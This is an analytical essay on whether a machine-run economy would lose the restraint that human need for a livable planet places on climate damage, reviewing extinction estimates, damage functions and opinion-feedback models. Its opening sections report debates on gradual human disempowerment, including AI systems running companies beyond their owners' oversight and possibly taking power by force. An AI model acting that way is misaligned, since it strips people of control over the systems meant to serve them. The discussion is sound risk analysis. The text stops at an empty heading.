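Critch also doubted that the process would be obvious enough for leaders to hold a summit about it. He imagined two competing cultures that both want to preserve human values. Inside one, a business culture develops that cares only about efficiency and power. Its companies do well and its country pulls ahead, so the other country lets a similar business culture develop to keep up. The AI systems faithfully serve the people in these business cultures, who have stopped caring whether humanity survives.

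Christiano asked why the people who only wanted power should win, since someone who wants to protect humanity can also save, invest and gain influence. Critch replied that the easiest way to gain influence would often be to invest in the power-seekers' companies or copy them, and that people with a single simple aim find it easier to work together. Christiano didn't see why such an aim would make cooperation easier, because an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals so that the world could have more widgets would lose money and shrink. They never settled this, and it is a weak point in Critch's case, because allied companies devoted to production for its own sake could outcompete everyone else only if they stopped competing with each other.

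By 2024 Critch's argument relied more on people who would willingly go along with human replacement, and readers of that essay raised several objections. One wrote that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the main obstacle would be getting people to agree that extinction was coming and on what to do about it. AI could help with both, and a process that took many years would leave time to use it. This is a good objection, because if Critch is right that 1–10% of people would go along with replacement, at least 90% would not, and the minority would need power far out of proportion to its size. It might have that power if it included the people who ran the leading AI companies.

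Another reader thought that technology advanced enough to run the economy without people would probably kill them in some quicker way first. Critch largely agreed about the next decade, but he expected the slow process to cause human extinction later if people survived the arrival of AI that could do most human work.

Readers also questioned his remedy of building up industries that serve people. One asked how these industries could keep their political influence if people had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that people must keep some of that power "almost by definition" to avoid extinction. Another reader worried that AI-run industries would buy up all the resources, so that people would still control hospitals but lack the resources to run them.

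### Ownership and government without human work

The debate resumed in 2025, after Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose their influence even if AI systems did what their developers wanted. Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI-assisted coups, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He judged this kind of disempowerment about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. He also argued that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Pollution is a fair example, since people had full control of industry while it warmed the planet. An AI that considered the interests of its owners' grandchildren might have done better.

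Davidson expects people to keep their wealth by having AI systems invest for them, much as savers now pay fund managers. Kulveit answered that this would make people much more dependent on the state, which enforces property rights. A defender of the paper explained that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them may starve. The same defender noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. A critic replied that such rules would also keep out AI systems, and so would concentrate wealth among a few people. Those people would still need to eat and breathe, but they could protect their own food and air without protecting anyone else's.

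People might also legally own companies without controlling them. One critic of the paper expected people to keep the profits from AI as long as no powerful country gave AI systems property rights before it was confident that they were aligned. But an AI doesn't need to own a company to run it. If the owner no longer follows what the AI does, the AI can decide where to build and what to dump in the river while still paying the owner a dividend.

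Kulveit compares this to the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a lot of say over what it collected and how they spent the money, but now they have almost none. A commenter objected that English kings were forced to give up this power rather than losing it gradually. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before their successors accepted the limits. If the comparison holds, AI systems would have to take power by force, at least in some countries, and that would be a failure of alignment in the ordinary sense.

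Kulveit sees a similar problem inside governments. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may end up approving decisions they have no real part in. If the systems serve the president personally, the result is a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice the first problem and change the systems' goals. He also asked why AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Such AI would then enforce a law against poisoning rivers.

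In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, expects people to hand over more and more power voluntarily, even if each AI is aligned with its user and developer. He thinks people are unlikely to survive for long afterward. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested that leaders might agree to hand over power if they could be rich and powerful for the next hundred years before an AI took over. Once some leaders accepted, others would feel pressure to do the same. The fear of death that Shulman relies on wouldn't stop a leader from accepting, because the deaths would come later.

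Davidson and Shulman expect shareholders' instructions and governments' pollution laws to remain effective after people stop working, provided that AI systems are honest and loyal. Kulveit and Critch think people have kept this control largely because companies and states needed people, and that loyal AI would not be enough to preserve it once that need was gone.

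## The view that human need is not what limits climate damage

Researchers who have estimated the chance that climate change will kill everyone put it very low, mostly for reasons that have little to do with polluters needing food and air. Only so much fossil fuel can be mined or drilled, each extra tonne of carbon dioxide traps a little less heat than the one before, solar power has become cheap, and people can adapt to a lot. If these are the reasons warming will probably stay survivable, an economy whose polluters didn't need a livable planet might not be much more dangerous.

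There is also an economic reason to doubt that human need limits climate damage. Each person bears so little of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide that needing a livable planet gives them hardly more reason to cut emissions than a machine would have.

### Estimates of extinction risk

In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord explains why he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over a century. The term includes a permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction. He looked at models of up to 20 °C of warming and found that large areas would still be habitable, because coasts warm less and high plateaus such as Tibet start out cold. He knows of no plausible way for warming to cause human extinction, so most of the 1 in 1,000 is an allowance for ways nobody has thought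 of. He points out that nuclear weapons had existed for nearly forty years before scientists worked out that a nuclear war could darken and cool the whole planet.

Halstead (2023), in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, built several models of how warming could kill everyone directly and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000. His best guess for the indirect risk, mainly from warming helping to set off a war between great powers, is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. Ord and Halstead largely agree about the climate, but Halstead counts mostly dangers he can describe, while Ord adds a margin for unknown ones. No data can settle how big that margin should be. Most scientists think it is nearly impossible for climate change to cause extinction directly, according to 80,000 Hours' *Climate change*.

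### Coal, carbon dioxide and solar panels

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, relies on a German survey that lists about 12.4 trillion tonnes of carbon in the world's fossil fuel resources, nearly all of it in coal. Halstead argues that some studies are wrong to treat all of this as burnable, because much of the coal lies in thin seams more than a kilometer down, where miners could extract perhaps a fifth of it with current methods. Estimates of recoverable carbon range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes, compared with about 460 billion that people have released so far. To get much more, companies would probably have to burn coal underground and pipe off the gas. The idea dates from the 19th century, but nobody has yet made it profitable, and a Spanish trial in 1997 ended in an explosion.

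If people burned all the recoverable fuel, Halstead expects about 7 °C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5 °C. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Burning three trillion tonnes of carbon produces 11 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and at 0.1 °C for every 200 billion tonnes, that adds 5.5 °C to the 1.4 °C so far. The fuel supply therefore limits warming, but only at a temperature the Earth last reached tens of millions of years ago. Halstead also thinks there is too little fuel to cause a runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans evaporate, because that would take at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about seven times today's concentration.

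The logarithm in the physics of carbon dioxide sets a softer limit:

warming = sensitivity × log₂(concentration / 278)

Here 278 parts per million is the pre-industrial concentration, and the sensitivity is the eventual warming from each doubling, about 3 °C on the best estimate. Warming of 3 °C takes 556 parts per million, 6 °C takes 1,112 and 9 °C takes 2,224, so each further 3 °C needs twice as much extra carbon dioxide as the last. This diminishing effect protects people less than it seems to, because oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of each tonne as total emissions grow. The two effects roughly cancel, so warming has stayed nearly proportional to total emissions.

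Better knowledge of climate sensitivity has done more to lower estimates of the risk. For forty years scientists could say only that the sensitivity was probably between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The IPCC has since narrowed the range to 2.5–4 °C and considers the sensitivity 95% likely to be below 5 °C. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), counts this as good news for human survival, because much of the danger came from the top of the old range.

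The price of solar power has fallen faster than nearly all forecasters predicted. Halstead cites a comparison of 2,905 model projections for the 2010s, in which the average yearly fall in the cost of solar installations was 2.6% and the largest was under 6%. The real fall was 15% a year, which makes a system 80% cheaper over ten years, rather than the 23% implied by the average projection. The cost of coal has not fallen in this way, so the old scenarios in which the world returns to coal now look far-fetched.

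Cheap solar panels won't end emissions by themselves. Electricity accounts for only about 40% of emissions from fossil fuels and industry, and steel, cement, shipping and aviation are much harder to clean up. In a sample of 27 countries, wind and solar growth was speeding up in only five, and the researchers blamed politics and local opposition more than cost.

### Whether people could adapt

Halstead expects people in a world 4 °C warmer to eat better on average than people do today, because farming will improve faster than the heat damages it. But he also expects a significant fraction of poor countries to end up worse off than they are now.

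The strongest critic of such estimates is Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp (2023) argues that Ord answered an easier question than the one he set himself. Ord showed that some of the Earth would stay habitable, but people could still die out on a habitable planet. Kemp illustrates this with a scenario in which warming reaches 4 °C by 2075, partly because machine learning uses so much energy. NATO sprays particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which raises international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. The war stops the spraying, the warming it had masked arrives within decades, an altered smallpox virus escapes from a laboratory, and humans die out.

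Kemp gives no probability for this and says that nobody knows whether ecological damage could end in extinction. His better evidence is historical. The Mayan city of Caracol came through one drought with few signs of trouble but fell into lasting crisis during another of similar severity, by which time war and inequality had divided the city. If Kemp reads the record correctly, people's ability to adapt depends on the state of their society as well as on the weather.

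In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that scientists neglect the worst cases. They point out that IPCC reports discuss warming of 3 °C or more far less often than its likelihood warrants. They calculate that, on a medium-high path for emissions and population, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, compared with 30 million today.

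Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, reply that this path assumes a coal-dependent world with no climate policy. By their count, the most extreme emissions scenarios make up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. On a more plausible high-emissions path, they expect 2.1–3.5 °C of warming by 2100 and incomes that still more than double in most countries.

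Both complaints can be correct. A study of how wheat yields respond to an extreme scenario adds to the number of extreme-scenario studies, which Burgess and colleagues object to, but it doesn't explain what governments do when several harvests fail at once. On emissions, Burgess and colleagues have the better case so far, since the world has moved away from the coal-heavy path. But their case assumes that the economy will grow at roughly today's rate.

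### What a tonne costs the emitter

Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, spread evenly over everyone alive. (The US Environmental Protection Agency settled on a similar figure, $190, in 2023.) An emitter who looks only to its own interest will keep cutting as long as avoiding a tonne costs less than the harm the tonne would do to it. It stops when:

cost of cutting one more tonne = share of the harm × damage per tonne

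The right-hand side is the most that such an emitter would pay to avoid a tonne:

| Who decides | Share of the harm | Most it would pay per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 in 8 billion | $0.000000025 |
| A company with a million owners | 1 in 8,000 | $0.025 |
| A state | 15% | $30 |
| Three such states acting together | 45% | $90 |
| All of humanity | 100% | $200 |
| A company run by and for machines | 0 | $0 |

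The first and last rows are nearly the same. An average person causes about 570 tonnes of emissions in a lifetime, and these do that person just over a thousandth of a cent of harm, which is too little to persuade anyone to insulate a house. Economists call this the free-rider problem, because everyone gains from other people's cuts whether or not they make any themselves.

Most of the restraint that individuals show must therefore come from something other than their own need. Someone who cares about harm to strangers even 1% as much as harm to themselves would pay $2 to avoid a tonne of emissions, about 80 million times what self-interest would justify. An AI system that doesn't need to breathe could have that concern too, if its developers had succeeded in instilling it.

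Self-interest leads to significant emissions cuts only when people act in large groups. Suppose each tonne emitted does $200 of harm, and the cost of cutting a tonne rises steadily from nothing for the first to $400 for the last. A state that bears 15% of the harm, or $30 per tonne, would then cut its emissions by 7.5% on its own. If three such states agreed to count each other's losses as their own, each would cut 22.5%, and a worldwide agreement would bring cuts of 50%. A state can also charge emitters the $30 as a tax, which a company run by machines would have to pay like any other.

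So whether the individual polluter needs clean air matters less than it first appears. A coal company's directors need clean air, but its owners' stake in the climate, at 2.5 cents a tonne, is too small to affect a business decision. A machine economy could remove the larger stake that people have together, but only if states and treaties were no longer accountable to them.

Kemp thinks the free-rider model is wrong for climate change. Burning fossil fuel also produces smoke, which mostly harms people nearby, so a country that burns less gets much of the benefit itself. He cites an estimate that the health effects alone could justify a carbon price of $50–380 a tonne. At the bottom of that range, the state in the table would pay up to $80 instead of $30, even without an agreement.

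If that is right, protecting people's lungs has given governments a stronger motive to cut carbon dioxide than their own countries' share of the climate damage has, and a machine economy would lose that motive. But a government can also protect lungs by fitting filters to power stations, which remove the soot and leave the carbon dioxide. The health gain from cutting emissions is also spread across many people. In a city of a million people where a tonne of emissions does $100 of damage to health, each resident's share is a hundredth of a cent.

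Kemp blames the slow response to climate change on a small group that profits from fossil fuel while the public carries the risk. The industry has spent decades funding doubt about climate science and lobbying against limits. On this account, human polluters have behaved much as Critch expects machine companies to. Governments have, however, curbed some other kinds of pollution.

### Which limits would hold for machines

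The amount of carbon in the ground doesn't depend on who runs the economy. But at ten times today's emissions, an economy would burn 3 trillion tonnes of carbon in under thirty years, leaving people much less time to move farms and cities. How much carbon is recoverable also depends on technology. Robots could work in hot, narrow seams where human miners can't, and if they extracted 40% of the listed resources, that would be about 5 trillion tonnes. The studies that Ord cited to 80,000 Hours suggest that this amount would cause 9–13 °C of warming. Limestone is another source of carbon, because making cement releases carbon dioxide from it, and the world has far more limestone than any builder could use.

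Burning even 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would raise the concentration of carbon dioxide to roughly 1,250 parts per million if about 60% of the carbon stayed in the air. Some simulations suggest that low-lying clouds, which reflect sunlight, could break up at around 1,200 parts per million and add another 8 °C of warming. Halstead finds it hard to come up with a plausible route to that level, but a machine industry that burned all the fossil fuel it could reach would be one.

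Cheap solar power should be a more reliable limit on climate damage. A company that wants only to produce more will still buy the cheapest electricity, even if its board has no humans. It might even install panels faster than people do, since it would face no objections about the view. But many objections to solar farms are about land, and a solar boom that ignored them could take the farmland that Critch and Tsimerman worry about. Emissions from steel and cement would also remain a problem, and a growing machine economy would need a great deal of both materials.

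Adaptability is a different kind of limit, because it reduces deaths without slowing the warming. It may even weaken human need as a limit on pollution, since people who can cool their homes and import their food have less reason to demand emissions cuts. People also need money and freedom to adapt.

Michael Vermeer, lead scientist of a study at the research organization RAND on whether AI could cause human extinction, summarized its findings in *Scientific American*'s "Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?" (2025). The team concluded that AI would not threaten the species merely by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people would move to wherever they could still live, even to the poles. Making the whole planet uninhabitable would take a deliberate effort of another kind, and the team thought none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. This is evidence against the idea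 that machine companies could unintentionally kill everyone through carbon dioxide alone.

The RAND study is weaker evidence about a world in which people have already lost control. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complained in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the study considered only direct ways of killing everyone. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction by any means, over any length of time. A similar but less dramatic problem applies to climate change. People can move north only if someone lets them in and they can get land to farm, and in the stories about machine economies they have already been outbid for land. A few thousand survivors near the poles would also count as avoiding extinction under RAND's definition, but few people would call such a planet livable.

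### One limit among several

Someone can accept all of this and still believe that machine industry would lack a limit. The argument requires only that human need be one of the things that limit climate damage, and that the others be too weak to replace it.

Suppose that, at today's rate of growth, cheap clean energy alone would stop warming at 3.5 °C (an invented figure), climate laws would stop it at 2.8 °C, and burning all the fossil fuel would cause 7 °C. Removing the laws would then add 0.7 °C of warming, which is bad but survivable. If machine industry needed so much energy that it built solar panels as fast as it could and burned coal as well, clean energy alone might not stop warming until 6 °C. Laws that had seemed to make little difference would then be preventing more than 3 °C of warming.

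The low extinction estimates can't settle whether human need limits climate damage, because they are based on a world governed by humans. Halstead argues that a world rich enough to dig up all its coal would also have excellent clean technology and be willing to pay far more to protect the environment. A machine economy might well have the technology, but the willingness to pay comes from people who want somewhere pleasant to live. Halstead makes an exception for AI, which he says could set off an explosion in growth and emissions.

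There is also some evidence that restraint has already mattered. Ord distinguishes two pieces of good news since he wrote his book: scientists discovered that climate sensitivity had been lower all along, and emissions are lower than they would have been because people acted. Part of the fall in solar prices is also a result of people acting, since governments subsidized panels for decades while they were still expensive, in many cases because of climate change. Machines would still have the cheap panels even if nobody was left to pass another climate law.

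If human need is only one of several limits on climate damage, as this defense holds, then losing it might increase the damage a great deal or hardly at all, and we can't tell which from the argument alone.

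## How much climate damage slows emissions

Climate damage shrinks the economy, but this probably slows emissions only a little. In *Economic carbon cycle feedbacks may offset additional warming from natural feedbacks*, Woodard, Davis and Randerson (2019) estimated that this automatic slowdown would reduce warming by 2100 by about 0.3 °C if the world burned a great deal of coal. Deliberate restraint could reduce it by more than a degree, according to a model of how opinion and policy respond to warming. But it is much less clear how much of that restraint comes from people's own need for a livable planet.

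### Four factors behind emissions

Woodard and colleagues start from an equation known as the Kaya identity:

emissions = population × (output / population) × (energy / output) × (emissions / energy)

The equation is true by definition, because everything on the right side except emissions cancels out. It is useful because warming affects each factor differently. If output per person falls by 10% and the other factors stay the same, emissions fall by 10%.

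In their scenario, RCP8.5, coal use grows all century and warming exceeds 4 °C by 2100. They ran it through a simple model of how carbon moves between air, land and sea, both with and without the effects of warming.

The loss of population made very little difference to emissions. The estimate of deaths came from the World Health Organization, which in 2014 expected about 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050. Fifty years at that rate comes to 12.5 million people, about 0.15% of the world's population, and most of them would be people in poor countries who burn little fuel. Deaths would have to be far more numerous, or fall on much richer people, to slow emissions noticeably.

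Changes in energy use slightly raised emissions. People need less heating and more air conditioning in a warmer world, and the two nearly cancel out. Power stations, power lines and engines also work less efficiently in the heat, which raised emissions per unit of energy by 2.4%.

Nearly all of the slowdown came from lower output per person. In 2100, output was 22% lower than it would have been without warming (range 5.9–61%). Emissions over the whole period were 14% lower, a reduction of 304 billion tonnes of carbon. Emissions fell less than output because the worst losses come late in the century, after most of the fuel has burned.

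Together, the losses of output and efficiency lowered carbon dioxide in 2100 by 104 parts per million and warming by about 0.32 °C. They also moved the feedback gain from +0.13 to −0.02. The +0.13 comes from oceans and land, which absorb less carbon as they warm. This alone multiplies the rise in carbon dioxide by 1 / (1 − 0.13), or 1.15. With the economic effects included, the multiplier is 1 / (1 + 0.02), or 0.98. The automatic slowdown therefore has a gain of about −0.15 and removes about 15% of the rise. It would have to be sixty times as strong to hold the rise to a tenth.

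### How the sign can change

The 22% loss depends on the damage function, an equation that gives the share of economic output lost at each level of warming. Woodard and colleagues took theirs from a 2015 study by the economists Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel, who compared countries' economic growth in warmer and cooler years over half a century. With the most severe version of that function, the economic effects lower warming by 0.82 °C instead of 0.32 °C.

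The lower bound uses the damage function from DICE, a climate-economy model for which William Nordhaus won a Nobel prize. Losses in DICE are so small that the economic effects add 0.01 °C to the warming. One reason is that inefficient power stations and engines burn extra fuel, and the small loss of output doesn't cut emissions enough to offset this.

Woodard and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the cases in between. Each 1% fall in emissions per degree of warming lowers the gain by about 0.05 and makes the world about 0.1 °C cooler in 2100. Their central estimate was that emissions fall by 3.1% per degree.

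### Damage estimates in 2026

Economists disagree about whether warming lowers output once or keeps slowing its growth. If heat lowers output by 1% and growth then carries on as before, the economy stays 1% smaller than it would have been without the heat. If heat takes 0.2 percentage points off growth every year, the economy is 14% smaller after 75 years. The 2015 function assumes that growth slows.

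There are good reasons to doubt it. *Climate determinism reborn* (2025) points out that it implies any economy with an average temperature above 26 °C would have shrunk, yet Singapore is hotter than that and one of the richest countries in the world. The function also gives cold countries gains from warming so large that *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) caps them at 500% of normal output. When Newell and colleagues tested 800 versions of the relationship in 2021, they found no clear effect on growth. Versions in which warming lowers output without slowing later growth gave a much narrower range of losses, as *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) explains.

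Burke still expects lasting harm. In *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon* (Burke, Zahid and colleagues, 2026), past damage leaves the economy smaller than it would have been, and further warming widens the gap. Burke and colleagues estimate that someone who took one long-haul flight a year over the past decade will have caused about $25,000 of damage by 2100, according to Nature Asia.

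Howard and Sterner (2026), in *Methodology Matters*, combined 105 estimates from 38 studies into one equation, where T is warming in degrees:

loss (%) = 0.622 × T^1.5 + 1.775 × T^1.5 (catastrophes) + 1.997 × T (slower growth)

At 3 °C the three terms come to 3.2%, 9.2% and 6.0%, for a total of about 18.5%. In the 2023 version of DICE, the total is 3.1%. Most of the difference comes from the catastrophe term, which is very uncertain, with a standard error larger than the estimate.

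One of the studies they included was later retracted by its authors, in December 2025 (Retraction Watch, 2025). Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research had projected in *Nature* in 2024 that warming could cut world output by 62% by 2100. Critics found that this was about three times as high as similar estimates, and that faulty data from Uzbekistan explained most of the difference. Before the retraction, the central banks' climate network had built the study into its scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

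The three researchers revised their estimate of income loss by mid-century from 19% to 17%, according to Retraction Watch. Their institute, PIK, announced in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) that they planned to submit the new version for peer review. One critic still thinks the new version understates the uncertainty. When Howard and Sterner replaced the study with its critics' corrected version, the growth term in their analysis fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant, and the total loss at 3 °C fell from 18.5% to about 16%.

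*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) gives the highest estimate that still stands: 1 °C of warming cuts world output by 12%. Its January 2026 revision raised this to more than 20% in the long run. Neal (2025) points out that most earlier studies looked only at the weather in each country, but a drought abroad can also make bread more expensive at home. Bilal and Känzig used global temperature instead.

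At 3 °C of warming, their method implies a 45% loss by 2100, according to Owen and Schneider's *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*. Owen and Schneider take the result seriously but prefer local data, because floods and heatwaves hit particular places and a global average doesn't show which ones.

*When Forecasts Meet Reality* (Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, 2026) is the best check of these functions against recent experience. It took the International Monetary Fund's five-year growth forecasts, which ignore climate change, subtracted the damage each function predicted, and compared the results with actual growth from 2011 to 2019. Even the best functions reduced the forecast error by only about 6%. Bilal and Känzig's function predicted large losses in Canada and Japan that did not occur. But the world warmed by only about 0.2 °C in those years, so the test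 provides little evidence about losses at 3 °C.

Damage estimates could still rise. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner found in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (November 2026) that accounting for how warming differs between seasons adds about 16% to estimated mid-century damage.

As a rough calculation, suppose the world is heading for 3 °C of warming in 2100, the estimated losses grow in proportion to warming, and emissions fall by the same percentage as output. Warming would average about 2.2 °C between now and 2100, so the average loss would be about 73% of the loss at 3 °C. The 1.6 °C of warming still to come would shrink by the same percentage as average output.

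| Damage estimate | Output lost at 3 °C | Warming avoided by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2023 version | 3.1% | 0.04 °C |
| Howard and Sterner, with catastrophes | 12.5% | 0.15 °C |
| Howard and Sterner, with catastrophes and slower growth | 18.5% | 0.22 °C |
| Bilal and Känzig | 45% | 0.53 °C |

These figures are probably a little high, because the same method gives about 0.4 °C for Woodard and colleagues' scenario instead of their 0.32 °C. Losing nearly half of the world's output would prevent only about half a degree of warming.

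Emissions might not fall below today's level. An economy that grows by 2% a year is 4.4 times as large after 75 years. If it then loses 45% of its output, it is still 2.4 times its original size. Discussing an earlier version of his results in an interview with Harvard (2024), Bilal said that people might still be richer in 2100 than they are today, but only half as rich as they would have been without climate change.

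### An economy indifferent to heat

The automatic slowdown would disappear in an economy that warming could not harm. Woodard and colleagues also modeled this case, by letting warming affect the oceans and land but not the economy. Carbon dioxide in 2100 was 104 parts per million higher than in their full model, and the world was 0.32 °C warmer. Emissions at today's rate add that much warming in about 16 years, and an economy that emitted ten times as much would add it in about 19 months.

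On the milder path to 3 °C, their central estimate of 3.1% per degree implies that the slowdown prevents only about 0.1 °C of warming. So if a machine economy lacked only this automatic slowdown, the economy's size would matter far more than its insensitivity to heat.

The comparison probably overstates what would be lost, because heat would harm a machine economy too. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) lists ways climate change damages the economy. Some involve human bodies, such as illness, failed harvests and slower work in the heat. Others would also affect machines, such as broken infrastructure, power stations without cooling water and rivers too shallow for barges.

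Nordqvist (2026) estimates in *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* that work slowed by heat adds $41 to the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide. That is about a fifth of the US government's $190 estimate for other damage, although the two estimates rest on different assumptions. An economy without human workers would avoid this cost but would still have to repair its bridges.

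The model also uses the same mix of fuels for a poorer economy. But a country that has lost a fifth of its income might keep its old coal plants running because it can't afford to replace them, and the slowdown would then be weaker than modeled. Woodard and colleagues themselves warn that such losses would make it harder to cut emissions and to adapt.

The biggest gap in the evidence is at high temperatures, where the gain would have to be much stronger for human need to limit emissions effectively. In Howard and Sterner's equation, raising warming from 3 °C to 6 °C multiplies the basic and catastrophic losses by only 2.8, to about 35% of output. In 2012, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a much steeper curve, with losses of about 3% at 3 °C, 50% at 6 °C and 99% at 12 °C. His curve would stop almost any economy that depends on people, but he chose the numbers by judgment. No modern economy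 has experienced 6 °C of global warming, so neither curve has been tested at that level.

### From warm weather to climate policy

Deliberate restraint is harder to model, because harm has to change people's minds and then the law. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) is the most complete attempt. Most climate models use climate policy as an input, but in this paper's model, policy depends on public opinion, which depends partly on the weather.

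The model contains eight feedbacks. Four of them concern what people think:

- People drift toward the opinions of those around them.
- Unusually warm weather persuades some people to support climate policy.
- A new climate law signals that other people approve of it.
- Supporters who change their own habits, for example by installing solar panels, become more persuasive.

Such habits also spread as they become cheaper and more normal. In politics, a new policy can create industries that defend it or provoke existing ones to fight it. Clean technology gets cheaper as companies build more of it. The last feedback is the automatic slowdown, which Moore and colleagues took from Woodard and colleagues.

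The model sorts people into supporters of climate policy, opponents and neutrals. Each year it combines the warming trend with random weather, and an unusually warm year moves some people toward support. If enough people support climate policy, governments raise the price of carbon, though political institutions can resist the change. Rich countries act first, and the rest of the world follows some years later.

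Two biases can weaken the effect of the weather. Opponents may pay more attention to cold spells than to warm ones, and supporters may do the opposite. People may also forget what the weather used to be like, which researchers call shifting baselines. In the model, people with shifting baselines compare this year's weather only with that of the past eight years.

The planet is about 1.4 °C warmer than it was in the late 19th century, but at the current rate of warming it is only about 0.1 °C warmer than its average over the past eight years. In most towns the temperature varies by much more than that from one year to the next, so someone who remembers only those eight years would often conclude that it had been a cold year.

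Moore and colleagues first chose settings that would show these effects clearly. When people remembered the original climate, even a very weak response to the weather eventually brought the whole population to support climate policy. When people's sense of normal weather shifted and opponents strongly favored evidence for their own side, paying more attention to the weather left more opponents in 2050, because they took each cold spell as confirmation of their views.

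To find realistic settings, they then ran the model for 2013–2020 and compared its results with opinion surveys and carbon prices in nine rich countries. In the settings that fit best, perceived warming had a fairly small effect on opinion. The test covers only eight years, but it is the study's most direct evidence on whether noticing climate change makes people act.

Finally, they simulated 100,000 possible futures, which fell into five clusters:

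| Cluster | Share of futures | Warming by the 2090s | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | Support spreads fast and technology works well |
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Emissions peak in the early 2030s |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Policy is the same, but clean technology stays expensive |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | Baselines shift and politics responds slowly |
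| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | Divided opinion delays policy until after 2080 |

With no climate policy, the model's starting scenario reaches 3.9 °C of warming. The average across the clusters is about 2.3 °C, so the feedbacks reduce warming by about 1.6 °C. By the rough method used above, the automatic slowdown accounts for perhaps 0.2 °C of that reduction.

Human need can't explain all of the remaining 1.4 °C. Some of it comes from conformity and from cheaper technology, which a machine economy could also buy. The delayed recognition cluster gives a rough idea of how much perception matters. It ends up 0.8 °C warmer than the modal path, but perception explains only part of that difference, because support also spreads more slowly in that cluster and governments are less responsive.

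Warm weather in this model also affects people only by convincing them that the climate is changing, not by making them hungry or ill. An AI system could read the temperature record without forgetting the past, so it might notice warming better than people do, but it might lack a reason to care about it.

### Regions that feel the damage differently

*Implications of regional variations in climate change vulnerability and mitigation behaviour* (Punnavajhala, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) models five world regions in which people weigh the cost of clean energy against climate damage and pressure from their neighbors. In the model, people tend to change their choice when they would gain from it, and they change faster if they talk to each other more.

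In the baseline, most people in Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa begin soon after 2030 to support cutting emissions. Rich countries reach majority support only around 2060, because they use more energy per person and expect less damage. In Russia and its neighbors, support falls almost to zero by 2090.

Harm in one region can also delay emissions cuts in another. In one set of runs, the poorer regions respond to warming so quickly that temperatures rise more slowly for a while. Rich countries then feel less damage and free ride, putting off action until after 2080. Warming peaks at almost 3.1 °C, compared with 2.5 °C when opinions spread at a moderate speed.

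These results show how harm could restrain pollution, but not how strongly it does. Punnavajhala and colleagues tuned the weight that people give to climate damage until the model matched standard emissions scenarios, rather than measuring it from how people behaved after being harmed.

### Voting after fires, floods and heat

Studies of elections come closer to measuring how much climate damage slows emissions. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) found that support for costly climate measures on California ballots rose by 5–6 percentage points among people who lived within 5 kilometers of a recent wildfire. The effect faded to almost nothing beyond 15 kilometers. It appeared mainly in areas that voted Democratic and was close to zero in Republican ones.

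That is a large effect on a small number of people. If a hypothetical 5% of a state's voters lived that close to a fire, a 6-point rise among them would add only 0.3 points to the statewide result. This could decide a close vote, but it would take many fires to change the politics of a whole state.

Floods can have a similar effect. Leonardo Baccini and Lucas Leemann (2021) studied Swiss referendums and found that in places that had recently flooded, the share of votes for climate protection could rise by 20%, for example from 40% to 48%.

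Roman Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) compared temperature records with surveys and European Parliament election results. Unusual warmth, heatwaves and dry spells increased concern about the environment and votes for Green parties. The effect was weaker around the Mediterranean, where people are more used to heat. It also depended on income, and living through extreme weather made people more willing to support climate action only where the economy was doing well.

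If that pattern holds more widely, one form of the human brake could weaken the other. Damage severe enough to shrink the economy would cut emissions automatically, but it would also make people too worried about their income to vote for climate laws.

### Comparing the two

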